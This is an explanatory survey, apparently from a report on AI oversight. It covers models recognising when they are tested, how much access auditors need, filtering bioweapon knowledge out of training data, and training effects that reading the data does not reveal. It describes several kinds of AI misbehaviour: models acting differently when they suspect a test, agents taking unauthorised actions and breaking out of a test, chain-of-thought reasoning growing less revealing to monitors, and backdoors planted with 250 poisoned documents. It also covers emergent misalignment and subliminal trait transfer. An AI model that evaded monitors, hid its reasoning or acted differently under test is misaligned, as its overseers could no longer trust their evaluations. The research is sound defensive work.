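Behavioural testing relies on the assumption that the model would act the same way outside the test. That assumption is in doubt for current models because many can tell a test from ordinary use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They asked 12 models a few yes-or-no questions about the source of each of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated an evaluation.

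The researchers summarised the results with a measure called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose someone picks one test transcript and one real conversation at random. Leaving ties aside,

AUROC = P(the test transcript gets the higher score)

On AUROC, a model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. AUROC measures how well a model ranks transcripts, so a score of 0.89 does not mean that it labels 89% of them correctly. The share it labels correctly also depends on the cut-off and on how common tests are among the transcripts.

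The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study were each better than their predecessors at recognising tests. The true figures may be higher, since recognising a test is an ability that has to be elicited. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to suit one model could give near-chance results on another. However, they measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. A model might never consider the matter unprompted, or might ignore it.

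Reports from developers and evaluators show that models do consider whether they are being tested. Apollo examined GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and found that at the highest reasoning setting the model expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo, which had three days for its work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Written reasoning may also understate how often models recognise tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 recognised them at significant rates and did not always put this into words.

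A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it expects someone to check, or more carelessly because it thinks nothing in a simulation is real. In AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted flaws in them. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the exercises are weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But in earlier, real incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. An overseer therefore can't dismiss a bad result just because the model suspected a test.

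Testers can make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's endings and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even with these realistic tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, against 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The difference in flagged misbehaviour persisted when OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model had mentioned a test.

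This is probably the best evidence in the system card that the newer model behaves better. However, the monitor relied on the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning.

### Changes after release

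Test results also go out of date, because developers keep updating their systems and users change what they do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

Tests of a model that answers requests may not cover an agent that acts unprompted through a person's accounts, even if the weights are identical. For example, OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added an appendix on Dots, always-on personal agents that run on the same model.

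Overseers can respond by continuing to test after release. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating this as a statistical problem, in which auditors keep estimating the risk that a system in use has broken a stated limit. Someone still has to define the limit. They cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that its errors fell disproportionately on Black defendants, while its developer replied, using the same data, that it met a different standard of fairness.

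### How much access, how many queries

So far the tester has mostly worked from a model's outputs and written reasoning. An auditor can ask for more, but companies resist, and even serious incidents have not settled how much access auditors should get. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, there was only one outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days on seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

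*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that episode and tries to measure what each of these resources gives an auditor. The study varied access, from the model's output alone to its internal layers, the successive stages of computation between input and output. It also varied "data", meaning the number of queries the auditor can make or the number of transcripts available, not the training data. Finally, it varied compute, measured as the size of the auditor's own tool, a small neural network called a probe that learns to carry out the audit.

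| Audit task | Models audited | Queries or transcripts | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 | Queries and compute |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 | Access to internals |
| Detect lies | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 | Access to one internal layer |

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For a model f and groups A = 0 and A = 1,

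gap = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Larger probes reduced the estimate's average error by 0.02 to 0.10. When the probes were large enough, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, and an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate two averages.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's answer to a different one, chosen so that the answer is wrong but looks plausible. An auditor who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50), regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Access to the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, access to the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05 more. Faking all the internal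 computations that lead to an answer is harder than swapping the answer, which a developer can do easily. Additional queries stopped helping much after about 100.

To test lie detection, the researchers used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models were instructed to deceive in some cases, and the probe had to distinguish lies from honest replies without seeing the instructions. Access to the layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. More queries only partly made up for missing access. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer.

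The lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most transcripts, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. On one of those other kinds, in which a model under pressure from a harmful request gives a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did about as well as chance. Extra transcripts often made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probes became more closely fitted to the first kind. An overseer who chose such a detector for its 0.99 score would be badly misled about how it might perform on lies that nobody had collected yet.

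These results support deciding access task by task, as Goyal and colleagues recommend. The exact figures deserve less weight, because two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and a better-designed probe might get more out of the same access. The experiments did not vary access to training data, so they can't show what it would add. The paper mentions an earlier exercise in which auditors with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to an API (a query-only interface) did not. That comparison cannot separate the value of the data from that of the weights.

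### Questions that testing leaves open

No test of a model can show whether its developer obtained the training data lawfully. If two developers trained identical models on the same books, one using licensed copies and the other pirated ones, every test would give the same results for both. Vadlamani and colleagues note that model evaluation commonly overlooks how developers collected their data, but more thorough testing would not fix this.

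Tests can partly explain a behaviour. AISI reworded the instructions and found that GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks depended heavily on what the model had been told about the internet. This shows what triggers the behaviour, but not how the model acquired it. The tendency could come from examples in the pre-training data, rewards in later training, or both, and each case would need a different repair.

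Development records can narrow down the possible causes of a model's behavior, but they don't always identify the cause. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its chain of thought than earlier models, which makes that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. The company tracked this control through training and saw that it grew especially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not caused the increase by directly grading the reasoning, but it was still investigating the cause when it released the model.

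## Removing dangerous material from training data and testing the result

Developers can remove documents containing dangerous knowledge before pre-training, then test the trained model to see whether the removal worked. Data governance and model evaluation are more directly connected here than elsewhere in oversight, because the developer changes the data to change a test score.

### From a definition to a test

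The developer first has to define which material is dangerous. Removing all of biology would deprive the model of most medical knowledge, while removing only complete weapon recipes would leave the ordinary papers that an expert could use to piece one together. The choice is also partly political. *Position* (2026), a paper on how people could misuse safety methods, warns that the same technique can suppress any information that someone dislikes. Many developers train on the same public datasets, so whoever filters one of these could shape other companies' models without those companies knowing. The software would look the same whether it was used for safety or censorship, so a reviewer would have to read the definition and some of the deleted documents to tell which it was.

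The developer then scores every document from 0 to 1 with a classifier and removes those above a threshold. Suppose that a corpus of one million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and that the classifier performs as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 500 |
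| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 10 | 80,000 |

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. As the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.1, recall rises from 60% to 99% and precision drops from 55% to about 1%. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes about 32 more harmless documents for each extra hazardous one, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 removes nearly 780 more for each.

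A classifier for biological hazards makes most of its mistakes on biology, so the 80,000 documents lost out of a million come mostly from that subject. The loss would matter little if it were spread evenly across subjects. If the corpus has 100,000 documents on biology and medicine, and nearly all the false alarms are among them, the lowest threshold deletes about four-fifths of the material the model could have used to learn about the life sciences.

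The documents a filter misses also matter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) added errors to a classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but it also lowered performance on everything else.

After removing the dangerous material, the developer usually adds other documents to replace it, trains the model, and tests it on the hazard, related subjects and general ability. A fair comparison needs a second model trained in the same way on unfiltered data, because a low score on the hazard might otherwise only mean that the model is weak at everything. These steps make trial and error slow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments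 as potentially expensive and error-prone.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took all these steps with language models of 6.9 billion parameters and published the models. They targeted knowledge related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the filter passed any document with fewer than two of these terms. That cleared more than 90% of the corpus, and a classifier trained on 198,184 documents could then review the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

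The stricter of the two filters skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keywords caught, which removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of a smaller, more specialised set used in the last phase of training. The milder filter used the classifier in that last phase, which cut the deletions there to 4.96%. It replaced the deleted documents with scientific ones that the classifier approved. Every model, including an unfiltered one for comparison, trained on 550 billion tokens.

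The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model can do well without knowing much. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after pre-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

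Filtering had a clearer advantage in how long its effect lasted. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pre-training. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times more than the alternatives withstood. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. They think an attacker may have more trouble finding good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

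Filtering training data cannot stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, which is a reason to combine it with filtering, but no defence they tried withstood further training and supplied text together. They suggest that a model with a search tool may add little danger, because its user could search directly. This seems less reassuring for a capable agent, which can find and combine papers that a novice couldn't follow.

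### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the tests of harmless abilities. Since blind guessing would get 25%, they calculate the reduction as

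(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filter thus removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but the filtered model gave only about 9% fewer correct answers. The unfiltered model scored only a little above guessing, so the test could not have shown a large drop. It's hard to say from this result how much the same filter would reduce the dangerous knowledge of a model that could really help someone make a weapon.

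The team had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so it used a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. It then scored each classifier on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Running the large model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers tried it as a second step after the small one. A model trained on the data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect the filter failed because real documents differ too much from the invented ones.

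O'Brien and colleagues were also surprised when they added false statements about biology to the training data. They expected this to further reduce the filtered models' knowledge, but fine-tuning on these documents often raised the models' scores on the hazard test, perhaps by making them better at guessing.

In both cases the developers had a plausible argument about the data, and only training and testing a model showed that it was wrong. Filtering happens before the model has the dangerous ability. The filtering records can show what the developer removed, but not that the trained model lacks the ability, because the model may learn it from documents the filter missed or work it out from harmless ones.

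The records also make the test more convincing. A model may score low because testers elicited its abilities poorly or because it underperformed on purpose. Real ignorance becomes a more likely explanation if the developer can show that it removed the relevant data, and more likely still if the model keeps failing after testers try to train the ability back in. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could use this evidence to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability.

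### Larger models and other hazards

Filtering seems to work better as models grow, at least up to a few billion parameters. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared deleting whole documents with hiding individual tokens, a method that can remove a dangerous sentence from an otherwise useful article. At the largest size, document filtering left a model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered one trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Token filtering reduced that equivalent to less than one seven-thousandth. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering slightly weakened their knowledge of biology.

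Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters with data on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. They speculate that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models gain more from the specialised documents that a filter removes.

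Experiments also show how much filtering depends on finding the dangerous documents. In one experiment, only half the data had labels, and the filter let the unlabelled half through. The filtered models still performed as well on the sensitive subjects as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. An alternative method reduced this to 60% by directing what the model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module that the developer can switch off. The developer could then leave the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and switch it off for the public, without training two models.

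The leading companies' models are much larger than any of these, and Roland and colleagues have not verified that the trend continues at that scale. Rathi and Radford say it might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

How well filtering works depends on the kind of hazard as well as the size of the model. Experiments with filtering toxic language have had mixed results, and some filtered models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.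 If so, filtering would do little to prevent the cheating and unauthorised attacks that behavioural tests have found.

Rathi and Radford tested a related worry, that a model trained without material on a subject could not recognise dangerous questions about it. After being trained to refuse medical questions, models built on token-filtered data refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. Models built on document-filtered data refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

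### What leading developers say about their filters

Some leading developers filter weapons knowledge out of their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from its open-weight model's training data, reusing CBRN filters from its earlier GPT-4o. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that such companies are "incredibly secretive" about their pre-training.

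More recent disclosures have done little to change this. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows the European template, describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It lists keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers as possible means of removing illegal content, which usually doesn't include virology papers. The summary doesn't name the hazards the safety filter covers or give the amount of text it removed. In the model's system card, OpenAI attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes in the composition of its pre-training data, but outsiders cannot check this claim from such a summary.

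The word "safety" can also cover quite different filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from its data, and left detecting individual harms to future work. An overseer who reads only that a developer filtered its data for safety learns very little about whether the developer removed weapons-related material. At a minimum, the overseer needs the definition of the hazard, the filtering threshold, the amount removed and the results of a test.

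### Biological models without viral data

Some AI models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of prose, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting a mutation's effects. Developers of these models have relied mainly on data exclusion as a safeguard. Evo 2's training data leave out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open's training data leave out many viral proteins. As a result, ESM3-open performed much worse on viral proteins and only slightly worse on others. No such comparison exists for Evo 2, so nobody knows how well it would have performed without the exclusion.

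In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without viral proteins in the data. The filtered models were worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but did about as well on other proteins. The gap grew with model size. The decline also varied widely between virus families. On one task, most of it came from a single family, while some others showed almost none. A developer who reported only the average could therefore give a false impression of how much the exclusion protects against a particular virus.

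Someone with access to the weights could use modest resources to recover nearly all of the performance lost through exclusion. For a model that anyone can download, a reassuring test result at release is therefore weak evidence about the safety of versions that people may make later. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that exclusion alone is not a robust safeguard, and that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary. They also stress that their tests measure skill at prediction, and that there is not yet a benchmark for converting such scores into a level of danger.

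### Access tiers for sensitive data

Access controls would apply before any developer builds a training corpus. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026), Bloomfield and colleagues propose that governments, research funders and other organisations restrict a narrow set of pathogen data that pose particular risks of misuse with AI. A scale of Biosecurity Data Levels would sort datasets by the dangerous abilities they could give a model, and each level would add controls to those of the level below. The controls would focus on new data about viruses, especially data on how they function. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a framework that would treat certain biological data like sensitive health records.

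Two other proposals overlap with this one. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes applying tiers to the models in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), with criteria for legitimate users and identity checks. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) presents managed access partly as a way to make data easier to use, since American biological data are now scattered across incompatible systems.

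One objection is that restricting data could hinder research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) finds the case for tiers compelling but asks how they would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep nearly all scientific data open and have governments regularly review the restrictions. Some control would not be new in principle either, since the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) cites guidance for federally funded research in the United States that already calls for security to match the sensitivity of the data. These replies work for ordinary research but only partly for an emergency, when the new data that laboratories most need to share could be the data that the tiers restrict. The system would need a fast way to lift the restrictions and someone with the authority to do so.

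Critics can also object that the data are already public. This is largely true of proteins, as Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge, and no rule can recall the copies. The reply is to focus on future data. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, favours managing access to the very large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years to train more powerful models. This could slow the development of future models, but anyone who wants to undo a developer's filter could still use today's data.

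Publication abroad is harder to control. A laboratory in a country that hasn't adopted the tiers could publish similar data, and developers everywhere could use a single open copy. Funders can attach conditions to grants that cross borders, which helps where a few funders pay for most of the work. These conditions don't bind a government that pays for its own research and chooses to publish the results.

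Even supporters don't know how broad the restrictions need to be. Yassif leaves open whether they should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a wider range of biology. Maiwald and colleagues offer some evidence for narrow rules, since their models needed data on a family of viruses to model it well, and skill with other families did not readily transfer. But the same evidence suggests that restricting data on one family would do little to limit a model's skill with the rest. Assigning a dataset to the right tier requires knowing what it adds to a model's abilities, and the most direct way to measure that is to train models with and without it and test both.

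## Training effects that reading the data does not reveal

Filters and access tiers sort documents by what they contain. That works when a document's effect on a model follows from its content, as it roughly does for facts about viruses. It doesn't always follow, so a reviewer could approve every document in a corpus and the developer could still end up with a model that the same reviewer would reject. In symbols,

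θ = Train(θ₀, D)

where D is the dataset, θ₀ is the starting weights and θ is the finished ones. The reviewer judges the items in D one at a time. The model's behaviour depends on θ, which reflects how the items act together and which model the training started from.

Experiments published since 2025 show that training data can change a model in ways that reading the data does not reveal. A few hundred documents can plant a behaviour in a model, and someone reading the training data would almost never come across them. Training on flawed code can make a model give harmful answers about other subjects, which few people would predict from reading the code. Training on lists of numbers can pass on a preference that no reader has found in them.

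### A hidden trigger from 250 documents

Data poisoning means adding material to training data to change how a model behaves. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, so ordinary tests tend to miss it. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

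They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. To measure gibberish they used perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token) )

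where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Predictable prose has a low perplexity and random text a high one. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned text made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about as well on both. Results were similar in fine-tuning, where the team taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

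Random sampling becomes harder as a corpus grows, because the examiner needs a larger sample while the attacker needs no more documents.

The backdoor in the main experiment, however, caused a nuisance rather than dangerous behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. It is also unknown whether the same number of documents would work on larger models, or for something as complex as making an agent take harmful actions. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a developer's dataset.

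Some follow-up work in 2026 addresses that difficulty. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted text from web pages through crawling and filtering. It notes that Wikipedia, a source studied in earlier poisoning research, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern corpus. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites findings that planted text can get into realistic web-crawl data and that the trigger need not appear in the corpus, so a search for it could find nothing. The same paper credits Souly and colleagues with showing that backdoors survive later training, but they expressly left that question open.

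### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In February 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this emergent misalignment. They paired each of 6,000 coding requests with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. After fine-tuning on these pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

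To the researchers' surprise, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time when they asked it a selected set of everyday questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Before the fine-tuning, it gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

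Control models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did those trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training data had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. A reviewer who scanned only the code would have given the same verdict on both insecure datasets, although only one produced a misaligned model. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent the answers seem to express. An assistant appears malicious when it adds a flaw to a user's program without saying so, but not when it supplies a flawed example on request.

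A competent reviewer would still have noticed the flaws by reading a small random sample. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared, so a handful of bad files would not produce it. The difficulty is in predicting what training on the data will do. A reviewer might reasonably have approved the data for a model meant to help test a company's security, with a warning that it would write unsafe code, but even researchers in the field did not expect the other effects of the training.

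The percentages need some caution because they come from eight chosen questions, another AI model graded the answers, and the rate rises when a question resembles the training data in format. Betley and colleagues accept that their tests may not predict harm in practice. Other groups have found the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, at rates of up to 40%. But most of these datasets were at least partly machine-written. When one group used incorrect answers written by people, the misalignment often came with incoherence.

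Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training schedules that would teach a model the narrow task without the broad harm, and found none that worked well. They also recorded the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text, before fine-tuning. The activations for a test question partly predicted how misaligned the model's answer would be after fine-tuning. The starting model therefore partly determined the outcome, and a review of the fine-tuning data does not cover that model.

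### Preferences carried by numbers

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a training effect from data that, unlike insecure code, has nothing visibly wrong with it. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything except numbers and basic punctuation, and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the results. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such shift. The researchers call the effect subliminal learning.

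Misalignment can also pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs. In one experiment, the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers trained the student on lists of numbers the teacher generated, after deleting every list that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of teachers that weren't misaligned. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed wrong answers and anything that suggested misalignment. About 8% of the student's answers were still misaligned.

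The researchers checked whether the filters had missed a subtle reference to owls. They inspected the most frequent outputs by hand and had a language model look for hints, but neither method reliably found any. Putting the number lists into a model's prompt, instead of training on them, had no effect. The trait also generally failed to pass between models with different origins. Any capable model should be able to read a hidden hint about owls, so this failure suggests that the signal is specific to the model that produced it.

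Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain the shared origin. For a student that minimises squared error, the core of the argument is short. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + d, where θ₀ is the common starting point and d is a small change. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix that turns a small change in weights into a change in outputs. One training step that shrinks this difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

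dᵀ(JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

so the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the inputs are about. If the student started somewhere else, d would not describe the gap between them and the argument would fail. The theorem covers a single small step and does not give the size of the effect, which in the experiments varied a good deal. Some animals did not transfer in some models, for unknown reasons.

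Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect to one direction in the model's activations. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. In their tests, subliminal learning occurred only with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that holds generally, the risk is mostly in fine-tuning and much less in pre-training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student often also picks up traits similar to the teacher's, so a test for the exact trait could understate how much the student has picked up.

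The requirement of a shared base model may also be a weaker safeguard than it first seemed. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a planted preference that passed between model families. None of the data filters tested reliably removed it, even when the defenders fully knew the method, and audits of the finished model detected it only sometimes.

### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

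If reading a document does not reveal its effect, a developer can try to calculate the effect instead. The direct way is to retrain the model without the document and compare, but nobody can afford to do that for every document in a corpus. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and a test query q,

influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the model's error on z, the direction in which changing the weights alters that error fastest, and g(q) is the same for the query. If the two gradients point the same way, training on z also improved the model's performance on q. The matrix H describes how the error curves as the weights change together, and its inverse corrects for that curvature. A large positive value means the model would have done worse on q without z.

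H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would have 10¹⁸ entries, and researchers therefore use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which it rarely does. Because the formula measures the influence of one example at a time, it can miss the combined effect of a group. If someone removed one of 250 poisoned documents, the other 249 would probably still create the backdoor, so each document's influence could look close to zero.

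*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked influence functions against retraining. The researchers picked a property, such as a rule of grammar, and trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had it. If only the first model learned the rule, the removed sentences were presumably responsible, and a good method should rank them near the top. The results below compare three versions of influence functions with an ordinary keyword search.

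| What the model had learned | Relevant sentences in the top ten, best version | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 86% | Worse |
| "Which girls ran?", not "which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from a corpus of openly licensed text | 35% | Worse |
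| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

Many of the other sentences were loosely relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", the method might return "the boy hurt his knee". For facts, it mostly returned sentences that mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. The keyword search did badly on facts partly because of how the researchers set up the comparison. The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, but the project still took 1,730 hours of computing on high-end chips, including failed runs. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

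A different approach learns to imitate the effect of training on subsets of the data, then uses many overlapping subsets to work out which examples matter. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) compared it with rival methods on models of up to 1.38 billion parameters that they had pre-trained themselves. They scored each method by the correlation between its predictions and reference measurements for 256 subsets of the training data, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On the largest model, their method scored 0.17, the highest of any method that could finish. It took 9.9 hours on one chip, compared with an estimated 116 hours for a leading rival. On the much smaller fine-tuning datasets, the best scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.46 across datasets.

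A correlation of 0.17 is enough to suggest which documents to investigate, but much too weak to show whether a particular document was responsible. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a comparison in which no single method was best at all three tasks of selecting data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts. Reuel and colleagues list attributing a model's behaviour to its data as an open problem, and it remains one despite these results.

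### Scoring data by the traits it strengthens

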